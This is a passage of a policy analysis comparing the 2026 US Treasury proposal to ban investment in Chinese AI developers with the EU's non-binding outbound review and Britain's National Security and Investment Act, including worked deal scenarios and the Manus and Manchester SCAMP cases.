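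The 2025 definition was also broad, but the tests for use and training compute excluded most ordinary software. Without those tests, whether Americans may fund a company depends on the definition itself.

This brings back a problem from the Manus case. If agent software is an SI system, a Chinese travel agency that builds a booking assistant on another company's model may have developed one, while a similar agency that buys a finished assistant probably has not. Carmakers that write their own driver-assistance software would face the same problem, as would much of Chinese industry. The meaning of "develop" matters much more under a flat ban than it did before, and investors would have good reason to seek an advisory opinion on it.

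### Why the compute thresholds went

Rhodium Group attributes the change to AI advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. DeepSeek's efficiency gains between V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash support this.

That is a good argument against relying on 10²⁵ operations, but a weaker one for banning investment in every developer below that threshold. When a measure stops separating dangerous developers from harmless ones, officials can either miss some dangerous ones or restrict many harmless ones, and Treasury chose the second. It could instead have kept the notice requirement for small developers and dropped only the free category, so that it would still have received information.

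Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's dislike of a "yellow zone" between permitted and forbidden deals may partly explain the blanket ban on investment in Chinese AI developers. The proposal has no such zone for AI, but it does have one for chips. According to Rhodium Group, investors would have to report deals in companies that make any chip not already on the banned list, including firms that only test and assemble chips, and in makers of equipment for older production lines. Bessent's objection therefore cannot fully explain the AI ban. Officials may also have thought that they understood the chip industry well enough to divide it into grades, but that nobody could do this for AI.

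### Who would count as Chinese

Treasury would widen the 2025 rule's tests of a company's nationality in two ways.

First, a company would count as Chinese if it is subject to the "control or direction" of a Chinese person. According to Rhodium Group, a company would meet this test if a Chinese government body, business, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management, "whether through the ownership of voting ...". For example, a company would qualify if a Chinese shareholder had 20% of its shares and a contract that let the shareholder choose the chief executive.

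Second, a company's principal place of business would include the place where it mainly operates, whatever address it gives for its headquarters. A start-up with a registered office in Singapore and its engineers in Wuhan would therefore count as having its principal place of business in China.

A holding company elsewhere could also be covered if Chinese companies that do the listed work, and in which it has a stake, account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating costs. This comes from a close reading of the draft in *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), a report by the trade publication Inside BCI. Treasury does not plan for now to publish a list of covered companies, so investors would have to work out for themselves whether a company is covered.

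Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably wanted to prevent a "Manus 2.0". It says Treasury had struggled to justify its review of Benchmark's investment after Manus moved to Singapore. The dates do not quite fit, because the inquiry was already public in May 2025 and Manus's founder did not move until July. But the general point holds, because both new tests would make it harder for a company to avoid being classed as Chinese by changing its paperwork.

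### Blacklists, small deals and American executives

Several other changes sound as if they tighten the rules for AI and in practice mostly affect chips.

Treasury would add the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military, to the blacklists that turn a notifiable deal into a banned one. The ban would apply if the target or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries is on the list. The addition would not affect deals with AI developers, which the proposal would ban anyway, but it would ban a notifiable deal with, for example, a chip-testing firm whose sister company is listed.

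Wiseman and Tang wrote that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. According to a closer reading of the draft by Inside BCI, that minimum applies only to notifiable deals, so a banned deal of any size would still be illegal. If that is right, an American could not invest $10,000 in a Chinese AI start-up. The stricter reading fits the theory of intangible benefits better, because a small investment from an accelerator may come with months of coaching. It would also prohibit an American from lending a few thousand dollars to a friend's AI start-up in Shenzhen if the loan could convert into shares.

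Americans who help run foreign companies already have to stay out of decisions on banned deals. Treasury would also require them to report personally any notifiable deal that they "knowingly" direct. Rhodium Group expects this to complicate how executives recuse themselves.

For AI, the reporting duty would have no effect, again because nothing would be left to report. But the existing duty to stay out of banned deals would cover far more of them. For example, an American partner at a venture fund in Singapore may today approve the fund's investment in a small Chinese chatbot company. Under the proposal, the partner would have to take no part in that decision. That could reduce experienced Americans' influence on which Chinese start-ups get money from foreign funds. However, the restriction appears to apply only to the decision to invest, so once colleagues had approved the deal, the partner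 could apparently still introduce the founders to customers.

### Three deals under both sets of rules

The difference is easiest to see in particular deals. In each case below, an American fund buys new shares in a private company.

| Company | 2025 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot firm in Beijing with its own model | No filing | Ban |
| Same firm, adapting a larger published model | Probably notice | Ban |
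| Warehouse-robot maker in Shanghai | Notice | Ban |
| Agent company with a Cayman parent and most staff in China | Disputed: notice or nothing | Ban |
| Same agent company after its Chinese founder moves it to Singapore | Disputed, partly over ownership | Probably ban |

Suppose the chatbot firm trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens to answer bank customers' questions. By the usual formula, that takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, an eighth of the notice threshold. At the speed and rental price that DeepSeek reported for V3, the training run would cost about $20,000. Under the current rules, the fund can invest without notifying anyone. If the firm adapts a published model instead, the original developer's training probably counts as well, and then the fund has to file a notice. The proposal would ban the investment in either case, regardless of whose training counts.

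American money would hardly change the technical abilities of a Chinese company that sells chatbots to banks. An investor who had helped other chatbot firms sell to banks might improve its prospects a good deal, and the ban would keep that investor from owning shares, sitting on the board or giving the company regular attention. Whether this improves American security depends on what the company does next. Most such firms will keep selling chatbots to banks, but one may become a developer like Moonshot.

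The robot maker's machines use a model to recognise boxes and plan how to pick them up. Because the company intends the model to control robots, the fund must file a notice under current rules, as Amidi should have done for Noematrix.

The proposal would have banned the Noematrix investment itself. The consequences would be more serious than those for a missing form, since Treasury could order the fund to sell and Amidi would have had to take all reasonable steps to prevent the purchase. Plug and Play could still have coached Noematrix without owning any of it. The ban would presumably not cover companies that make only robot arms that repeat a fixed sequence of movements and use no model, but there are fewer and fewer such companies.

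Under the proposal, agent software would count as an SI system without having to meet a compute test, which would greatly weaken Benchmark's argument that Manus developed no AI. The argument that Manus was not Chinese would also fail, because its main business activities were in China when Benchmark invested. Benchmark's investment would have been illegal, so there would have been no dispute over whether it should have filed a form.

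The move to Singapore makes the case harder to decide. After Manus laid off most of its Chinese staff, the place-of-business test might no longer have applied. But a founder who runs a company can presumably direct its management, so the new control test would apply if the founder is a Chinese citizen, wherever they live. A similar company could therefore remain off limits to American funds even if all its engineers had left China and new investors had bought most of its shares.

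That result is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping know-how out of China. American investors might help founders who emigrate to stay abroad. If the law bars them, the founders have more reason to accept money from HSG or Tencent and to keep a team in Beijing. Congress largely preserved the exceptions, so a complete purchase like Meta's would probably still be lawful, although an American fund could not buy a 10% stake in the same start-up.

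### Know-how in the draft

The Treasury Department begins the draft by repeating the reasoning of Biden's order, including the "intangible benefits that often accompany U.S. investments". It then gives Congress's reasons for the COINS Act, in which money comes first: the president should stop countries of concern "from exploiting U.S. capital". When Bessent announced the proposal, he spoke only of adversaries using American investment to develop critical technologies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee that investigated the venture firms, praised the Act for stopping "the flow of American dollars", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026).

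The officials who wrote the first order in 2023 said that China did not need American money. The 2026 proposal puts more emphasis on money, but its exceptions still reflect the earlier view. Americans could still buy any amount of listed shares that carry no special rights, and commit up to $2 million to a foreign fund. According to Inside BCI, the rules would also not cover bank lending, underwriting, licences or supply contracts. Leaving Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares open to American institutions would make little sense if Congress mainly feared the flow of dollars.

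The flat ban would block the transfer of managerial know-how better than the thresholds would, because it would apply from a company's first prototype. A fund could not take an early stake, so the ban would affect the young companies that have the most to gain from an investor's help.

The proposal could also limit the transfer of technical know-how outside venture capital, because the rules cover joint ventures and new operations in China as well as purchases of shares. Today an American company may set up a venture with a Chinese partner to develop modest AI, such as software for sorting parcels, and at most has to report it. A flat ban would prohibit such ventures. Because engineers from both countries may work together in them, this change may prevent more transfer of know-how than blocking all the venture capital deals would. Rhodium Group similarly warns companies that had taken the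 White House's deal-making with Beijing as permission to form partnerships in AI and advanced robotics. Work that an American company's Chinese subsidiary was already doing would probably remain exempt.

The ban would not affect hiring, published papers, open models or consulting. A bill now in both houses of Congress would extend the outbound investment program to some licences, but only for pharmaceuticals, according to *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*, published by MichBio, Michigan's biotechnology association.

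### The arguments for a flat ban

A flat ban would spare investors some of the hardest questions in the 2025 rule, such as how much compute was used to train a model, what its developer intends it for, and whether a distilled model's training compute includes the operations used to train its teacher. Officials would not have to prove the answers either. In the Benchmark inquiry, for instance, Treasury could have started from the product Manus was selling on its website, without asking how heavily the company had fine-tuned other developers' models.

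Under a flat ban, officials would also not need to revise a compute threshold every year as chips and algorithms improve. Nor could a Chinese company keep its American investors by training a model just below the threshold, for example at 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Craig Singleton, the think-tank analyst, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal signals to markets that "Washington is tracking where U.S. capital is flowing". Singleton sees capital itself as a danger, and on that view the ban's breadth is an advantage, since money is useful to any developer. But the AI part of the proposal would end the reports that allow Treasury to track lawful deals, so tracking is an odd thing to praise it for.

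Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, expects the final changes to be "more enforcement-minded". Treasury has announced one penalty in almost two years. A clear ban would help with enforcement because a small staff can apply a short rule more easily than a long one.

### The arguments against it

The proposal is simple on the technical side, but much less so when an investor has to determine whether a developer is Chinese. An investor can look up where a company is registered, but not whether a shareholder in Shanghai can direct its management "by contract, or otherwise", and the company may not want to show the contract. Jason Chipman, a lawyer at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the new rule "will require more substantial compliance programs". The prediction is hard to dispute, though lawyers like Chipman earn money from such programs. The expense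 would fall most heavily on small investors, for whom a legal opinion can cost as much as the stake.

The more serious objection is that the ban is too broad. By late 2026, it is becoming unusual for a Chinese technology start-up not to develop something that includes an AI model. The ban could therefore come close to prohibiting private American investment in Chinese technology, although Congress listed particular sectors. Most of the companies it adds would be small and ordinary, since the 2025 rule already covers the largest models and military systems. The same officials would enforce it, with more companies to watch and less information about which of them matter.

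Treasury now gets some of that information from investors' notifications, and under the proposal it would stop receiving the ones about AI. The size of the loss is debatable, because the filings are few and contain little about the help an investor gives. But a Chinese fund that replaced the American investor would not give officials any information.

Other investors could replace the Americans, because the rules bind only Americans and the foreign entities they control. Rhodium Group reports that Treasury worries about this most in biotechnology, where American drug companies would lose access to Chinese discoveries that European competitors could still buy. It adds that the rules may make Americans look like "liabilities" to foreign firms, and it expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching controls. In AI, the competing investors are already mostly Chinese. The absence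 of American venture firms from a seed round would matter little to Tencent and the state funds, though it might matter to a founder hoping to sell in California.

Published criticism has concentrated on biotechnology. John Crowley, who heads the industry group BIO, accepted the security rationale but warned, "We cannot restrict our way to success." The Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council said that broad restrictions could cut emerging companies off from discoveries and partners, MichBio reports. Treasury conceded that the biotechnology restrictions might harm public health or American businesses, and asked whether it should cover only advanced drugs. The AI ban could be narrowed in a similar way. Limiting it to general-purpose models, agents and military systems would leave out the parcel sorters and booking assistants, but companies would then argue over which systems fell into those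 categories.

BIO's argument about lost discoveries is stronger for drugs than for AI. An American drug company may need a licence or a partnership to use a Chinese compound, whereas anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. American investors in AI would mainly lose profits and the closer knowledge of Chinese companies that comes from owning part of them.

### Before the final rule

The comment period closes on 7 December 2026, which leaves Treasury a little over three months to answer the comments and write the final rule by the statutory deadline. Until then the 2025 rule stays in force, and Wiley says the new rule would not apply retroactively. This winter, an American fund can still buy into the small chatbot firm without a filing, and it can buy into the robot maker if it makes a filing.

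Some investors could benefit from the delay for longer because, according to Inside BCI, the draft exempts deals funded by binding commitments made before the final rule takes effect. If a pension fund signs a commitment to a venture fund in January 2027, its money might go into Chinese AI companies well after the ban begins. Treasury defended a similar exemption in the 2025 rule as fair to earlier investors, but those who sign now have been able to read the proposed terms since October.

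## European reviews of outbound investment

The American restrictions bind Americans and the foreign entities they control, so a fund in Paris with European owners and managers can still buy a private stake in a Chinese AI developer. The European Union has no outbound investment restriction. It has asked its 27 member states to review what their investors do abroad, but the results remain unpublished. Britain has no separate outbound program either, but its ministers can block a transfer of technology even when no one buys a share.

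### The 2024 white paper

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, suggested an outbound investment instrument in March 2023, a few months before Biden signed his order. Because the Commission drafts EU laws, many people expected a concrete measure. By January 2024 it had scaled back its plans. Table.Media's *EU Commission plans no law on outbound investment screening* (2024) reported that a non-binding paper would probably replace a bill, and Linklaters' *The long and complex road to EU outbound investment screening* noted that the paper proposed gathering information first.

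The European Commission's *White Paper on Outbound Investments* (2024) discusses know-how from its first page. The Commission's main concern was that European companies would take their own advanced technology with them when they invested abroad, whereas American officials feared that venture investors would advise Chinese start-ups. The Commission called some outbound investments the "reverse side" of exports that already need a licence.

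It also identified a gap in Europe's screening of inbound investment. Suppose a government stops a Chinese company from buying a European chip designer. The designer could still set up a joint venture with that company in Shanghai and contribute its designs. The Chinese company would get much of what it wanted without any European authority monitoring the transfer.

Other countries' rules offered little to copy. Japan controlled outbound investment only in fisheries, leather, weapons and narcotics, according to the white paper, while China's list of sensitive sectors included hotels, cinemas and sports clubs.

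The Commission did not know how large the problem was. It had bought data on about 12,800 mergers and acquisitions by EU companies abroad between 2013 and 2022, worth roughly €1.4 trillion, and on 26,000 venture deals. It valued the venture deals at €408 million, which would be less than €16,000 each, so "million" is probably a misprint for "billion". The venture figure also includes money from investors outside the EU, because it counts whole funding rounds. The United States and Britain received about 70% of the capital. The Commission could not tell from the data how much went into Chinese AI, because official statistics use older industry categories that do not separate out AI.

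### What the 2025 recommendation asks

On 15 January 2025, two weeks after the American rule took effect, the European Commission asked member states to review their investors' deals in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. Its *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63 of 15 January 2025 on reviewing outbound investments* (2025) is not binding and is narrower than the white paper in most respects.

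| | White paper, January 2024 | Recommendation, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Semiconductors, AI, quantum, biotechnology | Semiconductors, AI, quantum |
| Completed deals to review | Since 1 January 2019 | Since 1 January 2021, or earlier if of particular concern |
| Research cooperation and movement of specialists | Optional monitoring in their own right | Only as part of an investment |
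| Time for the review | 12 months | Over 17 months, to 30 June 2026 |
| Decision on a policy response | Autumn 2025 | No date |

The third change, which matters most for know-how, is that the recommendation covers research partnerships and the recruitment of specialists only when they accompany an investment deal. The white paper had suggested that governments might monitor these activities more broadly, since they can transfer technical know-how without any investment.

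The deals covered include acquisitions that bring a say in management, mergers, new subsidiaries, joint ventures, venture capital, and transfers of assets under a contract, including intellectual property and "specific know-how". Investments through a foreign subsidiary also count, but non-controlling stakes held only for a financial return do not.

The Commission's definition of venture capital borrows from Biden's order. It refers to capital linked to managerial assistance, investment and talent networks, market access and further financing, which are four of the order's five intangible benefits. It leaves out the fifth, standing and prominence. The Commission also limited its review of venture capital to investors who have expertise in the three technologies or have invested in them before. That limit makes sense for technical know-how, since a fund that knows nothing about AI cannot teach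 it, but less sense for introductions to customers, which need no technical expertise.

The AI part of the review is much narrower than the American rule. It covers generative systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and generative systems that rely heavily on biological data or are designed for biotechnology, space or defence. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of that computation, so a European stake in DeepSeek in early 2025 would probably have fallen outside the AI heading. A conventional facial recognition system like Megvii's would also fall outside it, because it isn't generative. The recommendation has no criterion for surveillance or robot control.

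The Commission's questions are better than the scope of its review. It wants governments to ask for any contracts on research and development, licences of intellectual property and the movement of key staff, none of which an American notification requires as such. Governments should also consider how mature the technology is and whether the destination country already has it. Above all, the Commission wants to know whether European investments "accelerate or increase" the development of critical technologies abroad. American officials had already decided the answer to that question when they wrote the executive order.

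A government could get useful answers only if investors cooperated. Each member state may choose between voluntary and compulsory reporting, and the recommendation creates no penalties. Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025) points out that the recommendation also does not settle whether the review should come before or after a deal closes. In the Cyprus Mail, Charalambous (2025) accepted that governments needed more information but objected that looking back to 2021 would burden companies and was legally debatable. A company may also struggle to reconstruct what its engineers shared with a partner four years earlier.

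### Unpublished reports and no proposal

The recommendation gave member states until 15 March 2025 to name a contact point, until 15 July 2025 to send a progress report, and until 30 June 2026 to send a full report. They sent the progress reports in July 2025, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Neither those reports nor any findings from the full ones appear to be public, so it is unknown how many deals the governments found, how many involved China, or whether all 27 finished the exercise.

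The reports are secret because they may name companies and describe their contracts, and the recommendation tells governments to classify the data where necessary. But a short summary of the number of deals by country and technology would reveal few business secrets and show whether there is a problem worth legislating about.

The European Commission had the interim reports when it published its next strategy, *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), that December. The strategy lists the outbound recommendation among existing tools but gives no results from it. The Commission promises to reduce leakage from research cooperation and investment in sensitive destinations, but proposes no outbound screening. Its new measures mostly concern inbound investment. One is a pilot scheme to identify start-ups at risk of a hostile foreign takeover and steer them towards European investors.

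In the same document, the Commission treats foreign investors as a source of know-how for Europe. It criticizes certain investors for building only assembly lines and bringing their own workers, and it plans conditions that encourage them to transfer technology. Its main example is electric cars, an industry in which Chinese companies are ahead. American officials have long objected to similar conditions that Beijing attached to investment in China.

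In its resolution of 16 June 2026, *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security*, the European Parliament asked for an outbound screening framework "as soon as possible". It named joint ventures, new plants, licensing, contract manufacturing and the relocation of research as routes by which know-how leaves. It also asked whether existing rules could cover "hire-and-license-out" deals, in which a large company recruits a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. An American-style rule on share purchases would not cover such deals.

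The Parliament cannot draft EU laws, so its request is not binding. In the same month, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called for a new instrument on China, but one that would make companies diversify their suppliers (Bermingham, 2026, *EU needs a ‘dedicated instrument’ to unwind China dependencies, trade chief says*). No proposal for outbound screening appears to have followed by early December 2026.

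### Why Europe moved slowly

EU governments did agree on a binding law for inbound investment. The Council, where national ministers vote, adopted it on 8 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*, 2026). Regulation 2026/1386 entered into force on 16 July, with an 18-month transition (Romania Insider, *The European Union strengthens FDI screening*). The regulation requires every member state to screen foreign investment in a common list of sensitive fields, including certain uses of AI.

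Even this law leaves the final decision with the country that receives the investment and gives the Commission no veto, according to A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and governments are reluctant to give it up. An outbound rule would meet the same resistance, and the EU would also be asking governments to restrict their own companies, which is harder than restricting foreign ones.

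Inbound screening was also well established before the new law. The first EU framework had applied since 2020, and most countries already had their own systems. Cyprus, the last country without one, introduced its system in April 2026, according to *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关* (Gao Ya, 2026). Outbound investment had almost no existing rules to harmonise. The white paper found that no member state systematically reviewed outbound deals for security, and several admitted that they might be overlooking risks as a result.

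Existing measures differed from country to country. Italy's "golden power" law, which lets the government intervene in strategic companies, already covered a few kinds of outbound investment. Spain registered investments abroad for statistical purposes. Germany and Austria ran schemes that insured their companies' foreign investments. These schemes provided some useful data, but they were also meant to encourage the investment that the Commission wanted to examine.

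In its China strategy of July 2023, the German government accepted that measures on outbound investment could be an important supplement to export controls and inbound screening, but it did not commit to supporting a ban. German carmakers and chemical companies have large businesses in China, and any wide restriction would cost Germany more than most member states. Few governments have said publicly whether they would accept compulsory screening, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree. The recommendation's wording suggests they could agree to let each government decide how to carry out the review.

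About 15 business associations, including Finnish and French ones, answered the 2024 consultation and unanimously said that monitoring would do no good, according to Agence Europe's *Private sector united against controls on outward investments*. The Commission later wrote that respondents agreed on the need to assess potential risks. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can accept that somebody should study a risk and still object to the paperwork.

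The Commission had good reason to be cautious, because it had no evidence that European investment was speeding up Chinese AI, and a rule written without that evidence might have restricted the wrong deals. But limited data cannot justify delay indefinitely. The Commission set out to collect better data in 2023, and three years later outsiders know little more about European investment in Chinese AI than they did then.

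### The British power over know-how

The United Kingdom, which left the EU before these reviews began, uses its National Security and Investment Act instead. The Act, in force since January 2022, lets ministers examine and block acquisitions of companies and assets. Assets include "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, and the Act gives trade secrets, source code, algorithms and designs as examples. Someone acquires control of an asset by gaining the right to use it, or to use it more than before, so a licence is enough.

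The first deal that ministers prohibited under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence. The University of Manchester planned to license a vision sensor technology it had developed, called SCAMP, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could then have developed, made and sold products with it. Each pixel in the sensor has its own small processor, so the sensor can do part of the analysis itself instead of sending the whole picture to a separate computer, as an ordinary camera does. This saves time and power and would suit a drone or a small robot.

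The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, stopped the licence on the grounds that the technology could help build defence or other capabilities that might threaten British security. The licence involved no purchase of shares in Manchester or Beijing. Under the American 2025 rule, a comparable licence from an American university would not normally count as an investment, and only export controls could have stopped it.

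The order is the clearest case in this field of a government controlling know-how directly. It denied the Beijing company the legal right to use the university's intellectual property, and presumably the help that comes with a licence, but what the researchers had already published about the sensor remained available. The Act also does not stop engineers from taking jobs in China, although Britain vets some foreign researchers before they may work on sensitive subjects. No public evidence shows whether the company later built something similar by other means.

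The system also depends on ministers hearing about a transfer. Buyers must report large stakes in companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, before they complete a deal, but nobody has to report a licence or a sale of code. Although ministers can call in a deal for up to five years after it happens, this does little to protect know-how, because the engineers who receive a design will have understood it long before the five years are up.

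Britain has relied on this Act to control investment abroad. Guidance published in May 2024 explained how it could apply when a British company invests overseas, and no separate outbound regime appears to have followed. Ministers can intervene if a company contributes its source code to a joint venture in Shenzhen, because the venture acquires an asset. The Act usually doesn't cover a London venture fund that buys 10% of a Beijing start-up, because the start-up must have some activity or customers in Britain and the fund must gain at least material influence over it. The Act therefore covers the technical know-how that companies and universities hold but not most managerial know-how, which is nearly the reverse of the American rule.

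### Four transfers under three systems

The table compares the three designs in force in December 2026. In each case the recipient is a Chinese company developing a generative model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Transfer | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund buys 10% privately and takes a board seat | Ban | Review, with no new power to stop it | Usually out of reach |
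| A company puts its training software into a joint venture | Ban | Review, with no new power to stop it | Ministers can block it |
| A university licenses a training method | Outside the investment rule | Perhaps a review | Ministers can block it |
| An engineer takes a job | Not covered | Not covered unless part of an investment | Not covered by the Act |

Export controls may also apply in all three places. The EU's entries are for a member state that follows the recommendation, and a member state with its own powers, such as Italy, might be able to do more.

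Under the American design, investors know in advance what they may not do, but the rules cover many deals that transfer nothing useful and do not cover licences. British ministers can target the particular knowledge that worries them, but they need officials who understand it and hear about it in time. That approach works for a named sensor but would work badly for the many small lessons an experienced engineer passes on during a training run, because nobody writes a contract for those.

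The European design does not block any investments, but it would suit a government that did not yet know which transfers mattered. Its value depends on how the reports are used and who sees them. If they show that European investors mostly provided money and a few introductions, the EU could reasonably leave venture capital alone and look at joint ventures. If nobody outside the expert group sees them, the US and UK governments will go on making policy without the only official review of how know-how moved with investment.

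### Whether Europeans replace barred Americans

European funds can make the private investments that Americans must avoid, but there is little sign that they have done so on a large scale in AI. Reports of DeepSeek's two funding rounds and of Manus's October 2026 round name no European venture firm. PitchBook found that rounds that included a foreign investor raised a growing share of Chinese AI funding in early 2026, but did not say where those investors came from.

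Europe has little capital to spare for large start-ups. The European Parliament noted in its resolution that European companies needing more than €1 billion to grow are frequently forced to leave the EU to find it. European investors are therefore unlikely to replace American funds in Chinese start-ups. Chinese technology groups and state investors have replaced the American funds instead.

Eastspring, the Asian fund manager owned by the London-listed insurer Prudential, agreed to buy MiniMax shares before the company's Hong Kong listing, so European-linked money does reach Chinese developers. But an American institution could probably have bought the same shares lawfully, so Eastspring was not replacing investment that the American rule had blocked.

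Small early investments could matter more than these sums suggest. A Berlin fund investing €500,000 in a Chinese agent company could introduce it to German customers, and American funds might not be allowed to compete for that role if the 2026 proposal becomes law. The fund would be less able to replace an American investor in Silicon Valley, where many of the most valuable contacts are. European investors are therefore likely to replace American ones only partly, since they can supply money and advice as well as Americans can, but not the same network.

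European manufacturers matter more than European funds for the transfer of technical know-how. In October 2022 Volkswagen announced it would invest about €2.4 billion in a partnership with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of chips and software for automated driving. Volkswagen's software subsidiary was to hold 60% of a joint venture. In this kind of venture, engineers from two countries work on the same product every day. Under the 2026 proposal, an American carmaker probably could not set one up.

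The United States did not yet restrict joint ventures or private stakes in Chinese AI companies, so Volkswagen was not replacing a barred American investor. It is also unclear whether China gained more know-how than it gave. Volkswagen wanted driving software for Chinese customers sooner than it could build it alone, so it was partly buying Horizon's skills. The EU review would probably have covered the venture only because of its work on chips, since its driving software is not a large generative model.

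### American pressure for alignment

The United States has sought its allies' support on outbound investment from the beginning. In May 2023, three months before Biden's order, the leaders of the G7 countries agreed that measures on outbound investment "could be important" alongside existing controls. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States pledged to cooperate on reviews of inbound and outbound investment and on export controls, but neither this statement nor the G7's committed Europe to a ban or a timetable.

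Treasury can also exempt certain deals linked to countries with similar controls, which gives other governments a small incentive to adopt them. If the final rule resembles the 2026 proposal, pressure for matching rules will probably grow, because American investors will complain more about rivals who remain free to invest. Rhodium Group also expects Washington to press for such rules.

The EU has reasons not to copy the American rule outright. Cleary Trade Watch's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* (2025) points out that the EU's review, unlike the American rule, names no country. Member states may still concentrate on countries with a higher risk. Naming China would invite retaliation from a government that already restricts exports of rare earths, and the EU depends on China for almost all of its supply. European officials also resent American rules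 that reach into Europe. In its December 2025 strategy, the Commission promises to strengthen the Blocking Statute, an EU law that shields companies from certain foreign sanctions.

The American rule already affects European funds that have American partners, American owners or money from American pension funds, and their managers may find it simpler to avoid covered Chinese investments altogether. These are also the European funds most likely to have good contacts in the United States, so Washington can restrict some of the know-how transfer that concerns it without any change in European law. It does not have this influence over a European manufacturer with its own engineers in China.
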